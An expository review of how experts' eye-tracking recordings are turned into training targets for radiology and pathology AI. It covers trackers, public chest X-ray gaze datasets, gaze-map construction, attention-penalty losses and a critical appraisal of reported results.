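# Expert eye-tracking as supervision in radiology and pathology AI

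## How experts search medical images and what an eye tracker records

Gaze supervision trains AI models to read medical images using experts' recorded eye movements, either alongside or instead of their diagnoses. The experts are mostly radiologists, who interpret X-rays and scans of the body, and pathologists, who interpret thin slices of stained tissue under magnification. Both reach a diagnosis largely by looking, but their reports leave out most of what they looked at. If a radiologist studies the base of the left lung for three seconds and decides it is normal, the report may not mention it, but an eye tracker records where the radiologist looked and for how long.

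### Central vision, fixations and saccades

The eye resolves fine detail only at the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and resolution drops sharply towards the periphery. Readers of medical images therefore have to bring each detail to the fovea. Krupinski (2014) explains in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* that they can do this by moving the image or by moving their eyes around it.

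The eyes move in quick jumps called saccades. Between jumps they pause on one place, typically for a few tenths of a second, to take in detail. These pauses are called fixations. People make about four voluntary eye movements a second (Wu and Wolfe, 2019, *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*), so someone who looks at an X-ray for ten seconds makes about forty fixations. The scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations, and dwell time is the total time the eyes spend on one region. Scanpaths differ considerably from one viewing of an image to the next, so researchers often pool many of them into a map that shows where people looked but not in what order.

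Vision away from the fovea is blurred but still useful. Researchers measure the extent of this useful field in degrees of visual angle. At 60 cm, a usual distance from a monitor, one degree spans about a centimetre. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe review, the useful field for faint lung nodules (small round spots that may or may not be cancer) extended 3.5° from the point of fixation. In another, which flashed chest films for 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule lay 5° from that point. The field also changes with the target and its surroundings, so any statement that a reader "examined 80% of the lung" depends on an assumption about the size of that reader's useful field. Readers also take in some information before their eyes move. Radiologists who saw chest films for only 200 milliseconds still classified about 70% of them correctly, so a list of fixations is an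 incomplete record of what a reader saw.

People's memory of where they looked is a poor substitute for an eye tracker's recording. In an experiment on ordinary scenes, volunteers looked at a picture for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had fixated. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

### Reading a chest X-ray

Radiologists learn to work through a chest X-ray in a set order. *Seeing through experts' eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a common checklist that runs from A to F: airways, breathing (the lungs), circulation (the heart and vessels), diaphragm, and external and foreign material such as tubes and wires. The radiologist checks the upper, middle and lower thirds of the lungs in turn, looking for the faint white lines of normal lung markings. If these lines are missing, the patient may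 have a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

Recorded eye movements are less orderly than the checklist. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981) noted in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* that radiologists leave large parts of the lungs outside central vision even when they report an adequate scan. Agreement between readers is easier to find at a coarse scale. Lee and colleagues had five radiologists read the same 41 films, divided each film into a grid of sixteen squares, and found that all five looked longest at the four central squares, which hold the lungs and heart. The paths their eyes took agreed only moderately. The grid result is weaker than it looks, since almost anyone who knew the picture was of a chest would look mostly at the middle.

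Radiologists spend some of their search looking at places where nothing is wrong. Carmody and colleagues tracked four radiologists as they searched ten chest images, six of which contained an artificial nodule, and counted "comparative scans", in which the eyes land on the nodule, jump at least 5° away, and come back. The radiologists made such comparisons for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 55% of those reported with moderate confidence, 83% of those reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they fixated but did not report. The paper also gives a base rate of 1.7% on normal films, but that rate is per eye movement, not per nodule, so it is not directly comparable. Carmody and colleagues suggest that radiologists need to compare a doubtful spot with rib ends and blood vessels that could mimic it. This is consistent with the group's earlier work, in which radiologists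 who had to view films in six separate pieces found no more nodules but raised 37% more false alarms. Dwell time is therefore an imperfect sign of disease, because experts also dwell on the normal anatomy they use for comparison.

### Reading a whole-slide image

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a tissue slide, often with billions of pixels, and no monitor can show all of it at full resolution. The pathologist starts with an overview at low magnification, pans across the tissue, and zooms in where something attracts attention. Low magnification shows the architecture of the tissue, such as the shape and arrangement of glands, and high magnification shows individual cells and their nuclei.

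*Zoom behavior during visual search modulates pupil diameter* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of the recordings considered here, in which 89 pathologists, 70 of them still in training, each read 14 breast biopsies on screen. They zoomed in or out 21,416 times across 1,246 readings, or about 17 times per reading, counting an unbroken run of steps in the same direction as one zoom. Two thirds of these zooms changed the magnification by at least 5×; experienced pathologists had advised that smaller steps rarely bring new features into view. Krupinski cites a study in which cytologists, who examine loose cells, viewed about 65% of the slide at low magnification and concentrated on particular details as magnification rose. She also cites observations of four gastrointestinal pathologists reading 41 cases, who took between one and 56 minutes per case, with an average of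 seven, and spent about two thirds of the time looking at slides.

### What the tracker measures

Most modern trackers shine invisible infrared light at one or both eyes and film them. The light makes a small bright reflection on the cornea. As the eye turns, the centre of the pupil shifts relative to that reflection, and software converts the shift into a direction of gaze, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. The reader calibrates the system by looking at a series of known points, commonly nine, so that the software can map gaze directions to positions on the screen. Some laboratories hold the head still. Al Suman, Russo and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial and time domain analysis of eye-tracking data*, used a chin rest 60 cm from the display. Other laboratories mount the tracker below the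 monitor and let the reader move within limits.

An eye tracker's raw output is a stream of time-stamped screen positions. Software marks a fixation wherever the gaze stays in one place for longer than some minimum, such as a tenth of a second. *What Was I Thinking?*, a study of pathologists grading prostate cancer, used a device that took 50 samples a second with an accuracy of 0.4°. The 2023 breast study used 250 samples a second, with an accuracy of 0.5° or better. A 300-millisecond fixation therefore produces 15 samples on the slower device and 75 on the faster one. Blinks and lost tracking leave gaps, so researchers either interpolate the missing data or discard the recording.

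Half a degree is about five millimetres, or some 20 pixels, on a 22-inch monitor like the one in the breast study, seen from 60 cm. That is precise enough to place a fixation on a lung nodule, but often too coarse to tell which of several neighbouring nuclei a pathologist looked at, unless the pathologist has zoomed in.

### Viewport logging

In pathology, slide-viewing software can log the viewport, which is the part of the slide visible on screen at a given moment, together with its magnification, without a camera. *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images* describes such logs for 32 pathologists and 1,073 readings of skin biopsies. Each entry holds the position of the visible rectangle, the zoom level and the time. Because the method needs no special equipment, it can record many readers at once. Walkowski, Lundin and colleagues (2014), in *Students' performance during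 practical examination on whole slide images*, used it to follow all 88 students in an oral pathology examination.

A viewport log records which part of the slide was on screen, and eye tracking records where within that area the pathologist's eyes pointed. The difference is largest at low magnification, because when the whole slide is on screen the log gives no information about where the pathologist looked. At high magnification, the screen shows so little tissue that the log approximates gaze reasonably well.

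The viewer's log and the eye tracker's record work best together, because the tracker reports positions on the monitor, and the tissue shown at a given position changes with every pan and zoom. If the top left corner of the viewport lies at slide position (X, Y) and each screen pixel covers s slide pixels in each direction, a gaze point at screen position (u, v), measured from that corner, falls on the slide at (X + su, Y + sv). This also multiplies the tracker's error by s, so an error of 20 screen pixels spans a length of tissue 60 times as long at 1× as at 60×. In the 2023 study, the viewer logged about ten entries a second and the tracker logged 250, and Brunyé and colleagues merged the two streams by their shared timestamps.

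### Sixty years of recordings, and three ways to miss a lesion

Llewellyn-Thomas and Lansdown published the first eye-position study in medical imaging in 1963. Using a set of radiographs, they found that search patterns differed between individuals and covered the images unevenly. *The influence of prior knowledge on visual search strategies* (Kundel and Wright, 1969) examined what readers know before they look, and later work confirmed that radiologists fit their search to the reason for the examination. The equipment of the period was cumbersome. In a 1981 experiment, Carmody and colleagues tracked radiologists' gaze to an accuracy of one degree using special glasses wired to a minicomputer. By 1990 Kundel's group had shown radiologists the spots where their gaze had dwelt without their reporting anything, and their performance improved. Attempts elsewhere to help searchers by showing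 them where they had looked have often failed.

Computed tomography (CT) later added a third dimension by producing a stack of cross-sections through the body. Wu and Wolfe report that when 24 radiologists searched such stacks for lung nodules, some kept their eyes on one area and scrolled quickly through the depth of the lung ("drillers"), while others looked widely across each slice and scrolled slowly ("scanners").

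The most influential result of this research is a classification of missed lesions into three kinds, which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody proposed in 1978 after recording the eye movements of readers searching chest X-rays for nodules. In a search error, the reader never fixates the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader fixates it briefly and moves on, with no sign of having noticed anything. In a decision error, the reader keeps looking at the lesion or returns to it, which suggests that the reader considered it and dismissed it. According to a 2019 review by Brunyé and colleagues, a fixation counts if it falls within 2.8° of the nodule, and a threshold of 600 milliseconds separates recognition errors from decision errors.

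Reviews attribute about 30% of missed nodules to search errors, 25% to recognition errors and 45% to decision errors. Al Suman and colleagues give these figures for "lung cancers", but the figures are for missed nodules. In 1981, the three original investigators restated that readers did not fixate within 3° of the nodule in 30% of misses, and that in the other 70% they fixated it but failed to report it.

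The exact percentages do not carry over well to other settings. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked four experienced radiologists on 45 chest images containing 33 nodules. The radiologists fixated every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average and for more than a second in 65% of the misses. A study of chest X-rays with more than one abnormality found very few search errors, 35% recognition errors and 58% decision errors, whereas some work on abdominal X-rays found mostly search errors. In CT, a larger share of missed lesions may be ones the reader never looked at, since one estimate has radiologists searching only 26% of the lung tissue. The line between recognition and decision errors is also partly a convention. Changing the cut-off from 600 milliseconds to one second reclassifies some errors, and a long look does not prove deliberation.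 The comparative scans are better evidence of deliberation, because a reader who keeps checking a spot against normal anatomy has presumably noticed it.

The broad finding that experts look at most of the lesions they miss has held up, at least on chest X-rays. A gaze recording can therefore mark a lesion that is absent from the report, but it can also show an expert passing over one.

### Labels, outlines and reports

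An image model ordinarily learns from examples with answers attached. The model computes a score for each possible finding, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the gap, over many thousands of images. The answer that takes the least work to provide is a label for the whole image or slide, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) or "invasive carcinoma". A label doesn't show where the disease is, so the model has to work that out, and a slide of a billion pixels has many wrong features it could settle on. Written reports contain more information, including rough locations, and hospitals already produce them. Outlines and boxes drawn around each finding give the location directly, but drawing them is extra work that patient care doesn't require, and it takes someone qualified to say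 where the abnormality ends. Difficult cases need several such people. The breast and skin biopsy studies both relied on expert panels for their consensus diagnoses, and the skin panel also marked the key region of every case. Location annotations are therefore scarce. The data that Lee and colleagues assembled for their experiments included 231,835 X-ray studies with reports, but only 1,162 pairs of an image and a sentence with a box drawn for it.

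Gaze data can provide location information without requiring experts to outline regions by hand, because experts produce the data as they read images. Researchers use gaze to train models by rewarding them for weighting the regions that experts fixated or for following the order in which experts looked. They also use it to check a model by comparing the regions it relies on with those experts examined. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* (2026) proposes both uses for pathologists' navigation logs, and also proposes measuring how an AI assistant changes the way pathologists search. However, after training a model to match expert gaze, developers can no longer treat the match as independent evidence that the model reads images well.

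## Turning a recording into a training target

Before a model can learn from gaze, researchers have to turn the raw screen positions into a target for the loss function. The usual target is a gaze map, an array the same shape as the image whose values are highest where the radiologist looked longest. Producing one involves several arbitrary choices, and researchers have no settled way to match fixations to findings.

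### From samples to a gaze map

The first step is to sort the tracker's samples into fixations and saccades. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded five radiologists at 1,000 samples a second. Their software detected saccades using thresholds for speed (35° a second), acceleration and distance moved (0.2°), and treated the steady stretches in between as fixations. This reduces a 300-millisecond fixation from 300 rows of data to one, which gives its average position and its start and end times.

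Next, the software converts screen positions to image positions. Radiologists zoom and pan, so for every fixation the REFLACX files list which part of the image was on screen and how many image pixels spanned one degree of visual angle.

A fixation is now a single point, but the reader saw an area around it, and the tracker may have misplaced it by half a degree or so. Researchers therefore replace the point with a Gaussian, a smooth bump that is highest at the fixation and fades with distance. The bump's height is proportional to the fixation's duration. Its width is a fixed visual angle, so it covers fewer image pixels when the radiologist has zoomed in. The REFLACX team recommends a standard deviation of 1°, a convention from research on visual attention. Adding up the bumps gives a raw map G, and dividing G by its highest value gives the gaze map M:

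G(p) = Σᵢ dᵢ · exp(−|p − pᵢ|² / 2σ²)

M(p) = G(p) / max G

Here p is any point in the image, pᵢ and dᵢ are the position and duration of fixation i, |p − pᵢ| is the distance between the two points in degrees, and σ is 1°.

Suppose a radiologist makes three fixations. The first two, of 200 and 300 milliseconds, are 1° apart at the base of the left lung, and the third, of 500 milliseconds, is far away in the right lung. A bump falls to 0.607 of its height at a distance of 1°, so G is 200 + 0.607 × 300 ≈ 382 at the first fixation, 300 + 0.607 × 200 ≈ 421 at the second and 500 at the third. Between the first two, G reaches 444. Dividing by 500 gives map values of 0.76, 0.84 and 1.00 at the three fixations, and a peak of 0.89 between the first two, where the radiologist never fixated. The radiologist spent 500 milliseconds on each lung, but the right lung has the higher peak because all the looking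 there was at one point.

Some methods divide the durations by their sum instead, which gives the three fixations weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Others turn the map into a yes-or-no mask. In *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023) cut their maps off at 0.15, a value they chose by looking at histograms, and reduced them to a 32 × 32 grid. In the example above, that cut-off leaves a disc about 3.9° wide around the third fixation, or 4.6 cm on a screen 68 cm away, which is wider than a typical lung nodule. Lee, Jing and colleagues note that the maps they used to train Gaze-X, their chest X-ray model, also mark regions broader than a box drawn tightly around the lesion. Gaze maps also lose the order of the fixations, but Gaze-X keeps this order by clustering the fixations into a sequence.

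### The public chest X-ray recordings

Much of the work on chest X-rays uses two public eye-tracking datasets. Both use images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital.

Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues made the earlier recording, EGD-CXR, with a single radiologist and described it in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (2021). He read 1,083 frontal images, divided about equally between normal chests, pneumonia and congestive heart failure, and dictated a report on each in free prose. The disease labels came from the hospital's discharge diagnoses, so they do not depend on his reading. He used a Gazepoint GP3 tracker, and the paper mentions a 60 Hz camera when describing the timestamps. *Eye Gaze Data for Chest X-rays* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) advises most users to work from the fixation file and not the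 raw samples.

To check accuracy, the team showed the radiologist a white dot 59 times during the sessions. The recorded gaze missed it by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 pixels vertically. On a 27-inch monitor 71 cm away, that is about 0.4° and 1.4°, so the average vertical error exceeds the standard deviation of the usual Gaussian.

REFLACX is larger and more precise, with 3,032 recordings of 2,616 images by five thoracic radiologists, made with an EyeLink 1000 Plus tracker at 1,000 Hz. All five read the same 109 images in two preliminary phases, then each read a separate set of about 500. They dictated free-form reports, and speech-recognition software timestamped every word. After each dictation, the radiologist chose labels from a list, drew an ellipse around each abnormality and rated the certainty of each finding. The ellipses make REFLACX especially useful because researchers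 can use them to check whether a gaze map is in the right place.

The 60 Hz and 1,000 Hz figures belong to different datasets, which is easy to miss because later collections combine the two. MIMIC-Eye (Hsieh, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) merges EGD-CXR and REFLACX with the patients' hospital records but adds no new recordings. It covers 3,689 images and 3,192 patients, and repairs errors such as truncated image identifiers. Only 1,683 of the images have matching clinical data from the emergency department, such as temperature and blood pressure.

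### One scanpath, several findings

A radiologist who reports an enlarged heart, a small effusion and a possible nodule produces one scanpath for all three. A model trained on a map of the whole reading would learn to place the nodule in the heart as much as in the lung. This problem hardly arises when readers look for only one thing, as in a study of knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, but radiologists ordinarily look for many things at once when they read a chest X-ray. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *GazeSearch* that fixations from the two public recordings often cover more than 80% of the lung area. When Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen trained a model with the same whole-reading map for every finding, it located abnormalities no better than a model trained without location data.

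Dictation can help separate the findings, because people tend to look at a thing shortly before they name it. *XGLASS* (Glöckler and Ropinski, 2026) cites speech research that puts the lead at about one second. In REFLACX, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues used 200 readings to measure how much of the fixation time before each spoken mention fell inside the ellipse for that abnormality. The share peaked about 2.5 seconds before the end of the mention.

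Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen accounted for this lag by testing many start and end points for the gaze window and keeping the pair whose maps best overlapped the hand-drawn ellipses. Their window opens 1.5 seconds before the sentence that mentions the finding, but never before the start of the previous sentence, and closes at the last mention in the sentence. Glöckler and Ropinski open theirs 2 seconds before the mention itself, and a November 2026 study chose 3 seconds before the sentence.

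These windows differ less than they appear to, because they are measured from different moments. If a radiologist finishes saying "effusion" two seconds into a sentence, a gaze peak 2.5 seconds earlier comes half a second before the sentence starts, which is inside all three windows.

Speech timing has other weaknesses:

- Two findings in one sentence get the same map under the 1.5-second rule.
- Software has to find the mentions, and it makes mistakes. For lung nodules and masses, only half of the mentions that the 2023 team's software detected were correct, though it did much better on pleural abnormalities.
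- A finding that the radiologist never mentions has no timestamp and so gets no target, even if the radiologist looked straight at it.

The rule may also suit only particular readers or equipment. When the 2023 team applied its method to EGD-CXR, the gaze data gave no benefit over training without location data. The team's possible explanations include the habits of the single radiologist, the lower sampling rate and the smaller number of images.

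To build GazeSearch, Pham and colleagues keep all fixations up to the end of the last sentence that mentions a finding. They then use a radiologist-checked table of the anatomy where each finding occurs. They work backwards from the last fixation in the relevant anatomy, merging neighbouring fixations and keeping at most seven. They also trim the start of the sequence until the reader spends at least as long inside the relevant anatomy as outside it. The resulting dataset covers 2,081 images and 13 findings. Filtering reduced the average share of the lung area covered by the gaze maps from 91% to 44%. A classifier given the image and filtered gaze reached an AUC of 81%, the same as with unfiltered gaze and above the 76% it reached with the image alone.

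That comparison is weak evidence that the filter preserves what matters, because the filter uses findings from the report and may leak information about the answer to the classifier. The scanpaths are also partly artificial. Each begins with an invented 0.3-second fixation at the image centre, and the limit of seven comes from a dataset of people searching everyday photographs. The filter also forces each path to end in the expected anatomy, so that ending is not evidence of how radiologists search.

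### Testing the targets directly

Researchers usually judge a gaze target by training a model on it, so the result depends on both the target and the model. In *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) tested the targets directly. They took 987 cases from REFLACX, each pairing one reading with one reported finding, and built a gaze map for each case in several ways, without using the image. They checked whether the map's highest point fell inside the radiologist's ellipse. They also measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map's thresholded region and the ellipse divided by the total area the two cover.

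| Method | Peak inside the ellipse | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scanpath | 0.406 | 0.201 |
| Anatomical prior, no gaze | 0.504 | 0.274 |
| Gaze from a 1.5-second window | 0.621 | 0.277 |
| Combined cues, 3-second window | 0.789 | 0.355 |
| Learned selector | 0.825 | 0.358 |

The anatomical prior is an average of the ellipses that radiologists drew for the same finding in other patients. It contains no information about the current patient, yet it beats the whole-scanpath map by ten percentage points. Enlarged hearts are always near the middle of the chest, and effusions tend to collect at the bottom of the lungs, so the name of the finding narrows down its location. A model that improves after training on gaze maps may therefore have learned only where each finding usually occurs, which it could learn without eye-tracking data. Gaze targets need to beat the prior before the improvement can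 count as evidence that the individual recording helped. The 1.5-second window beats the prior by 12 points on the peak, but the two are nearly equal on IoU.

Timing and anatomy work much better together. The combined method drops fixations outside the speech window and gives more weight to long fixations in places where the finding is common. If the radiologist says "left" or "upper", it also restricts the prior to that half of the image. As Lee, Go and colleagues lengthened the speech window from 0.5 to 3 seconds, IoU rose steadily, but the peak was most accurate at 2 seconds. They chose 3 seconds, the longest window they tried, based on IoU on separate validation data.

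The learned selector is a small attention layer that scores each fixation by its position, duration, speed and timing, together with the finding and a few words from the report. Training rewards it for putting weight on fixations inside the ellipse. It modestly outperforms the combined cues on the peak, by 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.063), with no clear difference in IoU. When every patient is weighted equally, the difference on the peak is not statistically significant (p = 0.077). With only a tenth of the training patients, the selector did slightly worse than the combined cues. Both methods also learn from hand-drawn ellipses, which gaze is supposed to make unnecessary.

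The low IoU scores are not as bad as they seem, because radiologists' own ellipses often overlap poorly. In the second shared set of REFLACX images, the average IoU between two readers was 0.37 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.27 for pleural abnormalities, though it was 0.75 for enlarged hearts. In 99.5% of the test cases, at least one fixation fell inside the radiologist's ellipse, so the difficulty is choosing the right fixations from a median of 114.

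Lee, Go and colleagues tested whether the patient's own recording mattered by using a form of shuffled-gaze control, in which the real gaze is swapped or scrambled. They replaced the recording with ones from other patients who had the same finding, described with the same location words. Matches existed for 948 cases, and peak accuracy fell by 0.282. If the selector originally did about as well on those cases as on the full set, the substitutes scored around 0.54, only a little above the anatomical prior. Scrambling the fixation positions within each reading similarly reduced accuracy to 0.553.

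The real recording therefore adds a good deal to what the finding's name and a few location words provide. But the swap changes the fixation positions, timing and lesion shape together, so it cannot separate their contributions. The experiment also does not show whether better maps make better models, because Lee, Go and colleagues did not train an image model on them. They also could not test the selector on an unfamiliar radiologist, because the main REFLACX files do not identify the readers.

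### Noise in the recordings

Some of the error comes from the tracker. *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction* defines drift as the gap between the detected and the actual gaze position, and lists changes in pupil size among the possible causes. Pupil size varies with screen brightness, which radiologists change whenever they adjust the contrast or zoom in. The REFLACX team recalibrated every 25 images in the main phase and had an average error of 0.44° on calibration targets, which are easy to look at. *GazeXPErT* (2026), a dataset of cancer scans, reports an average error of 1.18° on real lesions. That figure probably overstates the tracker's error, since the readers were scrolling through slices and had no reason to look at the exact centre of a lesion.

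Other fixations are recorded accurately but are irrelevant to reading the image. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who recorded knee X-ray readings for *Follow My Eye*, noticed that their radiologist did not always concentrate on the screen. In *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*, the researchers removed by hand the off-screen glances that the tracker's automatic filter had missed. The REFLACX screen had two buttons beside the image, so some fixations show a radiologist about to click. *Integrating Eye-Gaze Data into CXR DL Approaches* (2023) attributes a failed attempt to improve a model with REFLACX gaze partly to this kind of noise.

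Researchers clean up stray fixations in different ways. Glöckler and Ropinski delete every fixation outside a box around the heart and lungs, while Lee, Go and colleagues move fixations outside the image to its nearest edge. Neither method removes idle fixations that land on the lung.

The bias towards the centre of the image is harder to filter out, because the radiologist really is looking there. To measure its effect, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues averaged the gaze from all readings in their preliminary phases and fitted the average to each patient's chest. The average map had a correlation of 0.326 with the marked abnormalities, compared with 0.380 for the gaze recorded on that particular image. Most of the agreement could therefore be obtained without recording the radiologist's gaze on that image.

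Finally, laboratory conditions change how radiologists read. In both datasets they saw one frontal image on one screen, without earlier films or the patient's history. The EGD-CXR radiologist could not adjust the contrast, and he named pneumonia and heart failure much less often than they appeared in the hospital's original reports, which his team attributes to the missing clinical information. The REFLACX radiologists had to keep their heads within a small area, tired faster than usual and probably zoomed more than they would at work. Several of them normally fill in templates and dictate only short passages, so a speech-based method would have few words to align.

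These recordings also took considerable effort beyond the reading. An experimenter sat with the REFLACX radiologists to monitor data quality and recalibrated the tracker every 45 to 60 minutes, which sometimes took more than five attempts.

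## Steering a model's attention with gaze maps, and whether gaze is what helps

Researchers can use a gaze map in four main ways. They can penalise a model when its attention map differs from the gaze map, feed the model the gaze along with the image, treat the gaze map as a rough outline of the lesion, or use gaze to match parts of the image to sentences in the report. The choice matters in a hospital because a model that takes gaze as an input works only after someone has read the image in front of an eye tracker.

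| Use of gaze | What the model learns | Gaze needed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch penalty | To weight the regions the expert looked at | No |
| Extra input | To combine the image and the recorded gaze | Yes |
| Rough outline | To mark the lesion pixel by pixel | No |
| Matching image to text | Which part of the image a sentence describes | No |

### The mismatch penalty

The penalty is a second term in the loss function:

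L = L_cls + λ · D(G, A)

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, G is the gaze map, A is the model's attention map, and D measures how far apart the two maps are. The developers choose the weight λ. The gaze map has no effect if λ is zero, but if λ is very large, the model learns to reproduce gaze maps and diagnoses less accurately.

One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which treats each map as a set of shares that add up to 1:

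KL(G‖A) = Σᵢ Gᵢ · ln(Gᵢ / Aᵢ)

Suppose an image has four regions. The radiologist spent 70% of the time on the first and 10% on each of the others, while the model gives each region a weight of 0.25. The first region contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) ≈ 0.721, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ −0.092. These add up to a divergence of about 0.45 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With λ at 0.3, the penalty adds about 0.13 to the loss. If training moves the model's weights to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.18. It reaches zero when the maps are identical.

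This version of KL grows very large if the model gives almost no weight to a place where the expert looked. It only indirectly penalises weight on places the expert ignored, because that weight leaves less for the places where the expert looked. A stray fixation therefore does real damage, since the model has to keep some weight there. Other developers use squared error, which sums the squared differences between the two maps. In the example that gives 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27.

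*Follow My Eye*, the study of knee X-rays, computes the model's attention map with class activation mapping. The network's last layers produce a stack of feature maps, each a 16 × 16 grid that responds to some pattern in the image. To score a diagnosis, the network averages each feature map and adds up the averages using learned weights. Applying the same weights at each grid cell, without averaging, shows how much that cell contributed to the score.

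The same team also let the data set the strength of the penalty:

L_ac = (1 / 2σ²) · MSE(A, G) + ln σ

MSE is the mean squared error between the maps, and σ is a number that the network learns. When gaze maps fit poorly, training raises σ, which softens the penalty, and the ln σ term stops σ from growing without limit. The same σ applies to every image, so a careful reading gets no more weight than a distracted one. In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025) address this by weighting each image's penalty by the quality of its recording and the square root of its number of fixations. Their penalty sums squared error, KL divergence, a correlation term and the distance between the maps' centres of mass, and they phase it in during training.

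### Results with the penalty

*Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision* (2019) was an early attempt to steer a model's attention with gaze. It penalised disagreement between the regions a labeller looked at longest and the regions that most influenced the model. The aim was to reach a given accuracy with fewer labelled images.

The 2022 knee study, *Follow My Eye*, gave that hope some support. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues trained three networks to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4, each on five training sets of 200 to 1,000 labelled images. Only 100 images had gaze maps, which came from two radiologists. Adding gaze raised accuracy in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A small network trained on 200 images rose from 44.7% to 49.9%, and a larger one trained on 1,000 images rose from 61.6% to 64.9%. But another table in the paper gives 61.7% for what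 appears to be the same larger network trained with gaze, which would leave almost no gain.

The researchers also noticed that gaze narrowed the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, and concluded that it keeps the network from memorising whole images. That is plausible, but other methods also reduce memorisation. The joint sits near the middle of a typical knee X-ray, so a penalty that kept the model's attention on a fixed central patch might have had the same effect without an eye tracker.

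Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2021) got much worse results from an attention penalty. In *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, they compared the 2019 penalty, which came from Saab's group, with a new method on three tasks. The new method trains the network to predict a statistic of the expert's gaze from the image, alongside its main task, and does not use the attention map. One such statistic is the longest time spent on any one area of the image. After training, the developers discard the part of the network that makes this prediction. The table shows AUC, averaged over ten training runs.

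| Task | Image only | Attention penalty | Gaze statistic as second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax on chest X-ray | 0.815 | 0.783 | 0.830 |
| Any abnormality on chest X-ray | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.843 |
| Metastases on brain MRI | 0.784 | 0.653 | 0.808 |

The attention penalty scored below the image-only model on all three tasks, and by 13 points on brain scans. The new method beat the image-only model on all three, though the difference on the second task was well within the error margins. The gaze statistic that worked best varied by task. On the brain scans, predicting total viewing time lowered the score by 4.9 points, while predicting the longest dwell on one neighbourhood raised it by 2.4.

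The brain-scan result casts some doubt on the idea that gaze helps because it comes from experts. Three board-certified radiologists supplied the gaze data for pneumothorax, but the paper's largest gain came on the brain scans, which the researchers, who were engineers, read themselves after training from a radiologist.

Saab and colleagues also tried replacing the diagnostic labels with gaze. They summarised each reading by four statistics, including total time and the number of regions visited, and used a small labelled set to estimate how those statistics differ between normal and abnormal images. They then computed a probable label for each remaining image. Models trained on these labels came within about five AUC points of models trained on real ones (0.766 against 0.815 for pneumothorax). Matching real labels on pneumothorax took about twice as many gaze-labelled images. The model trained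 on gaze labels was better at finding small pneumothoraces but missed more of the large ones, probably because readers spend longer looking at small ones.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues report the clearest null result. Their 2023 network divides a chest X-ray into 1,024 cells and scores each finding in every cell. For the 1,724 training images with gaze data, the loss rewards high scores in the cells the radiologist looked at while describing the finding and low scores elsewhere. Another 187,519 images had only labels, so for these the loss requires at least one high-scoring cell if the finding is present and none if it is absent. Over five training runs, training with gaze improved the network's ability to locate findings but did not change its AUC for detecting them.

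Hand-drawn ellipses did not raise the AUC either. Even accurate location data added nothing to detection in this setting, so gaze, a noisier form of the same information, was unlikely to help. The team suggests that the very large number of labelled images made the extra annotation redundant. That would also explain why the result differs from the knee study's, where labelled images were scarce. The Utah group also tried adding the knee study's loss to its own and saw no improvement.

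In a 2025 experiment by Riju and colleagues on MIMIC-Eye, AUC rose from 0.821 for a model trained with images and region boxes to 0.857 for the full gaze-supervised version. Both models received only the X-ray at test time. Adding the dictated transcripts in training brought the AUC to 0.822, and adding raw fixations brought it to 0.834. The last step added the remaining 0.023, but it introduced both the attention penalty and a change in architecture, so the gain cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. The paper reports one figure per version with no spread across runs, and its conclusion gives the final AUC as 0.83 instead of 0.857. For oedema, it reports an F1 score of 0.86 with a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.79, which is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall.

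Some developers want to use gaze to fix a different problem, shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the disease. For example, a pneumothorax detector might learn to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. EG-ViT (2022) is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, and it uses gaze to penalise irrelevant patches. *FixationFormer* (Beckmann and Risse, 2026) reports that EG-ViT reached 85.6% accuracy on a public pneumothorax dataset. The paper's own transformer, trained without gaze but first trained on a large collection of chest X-rays, reached 86.3%. These results provide little evidence about shortcuts, which developers would need to test for using images where the shortcut is missing, such as those of patients with a pneumothorax and no drain.

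### Gaze as an input

Beckmann and Risse's model takes the scanpath itself as an input. It turns each fixation into a token, a list of numbers encoding its position, duration and start time. Every image patch then draws information from every fixation. In a second version, the fixations also draw information from the image. Both versions keep the order of the fixations.

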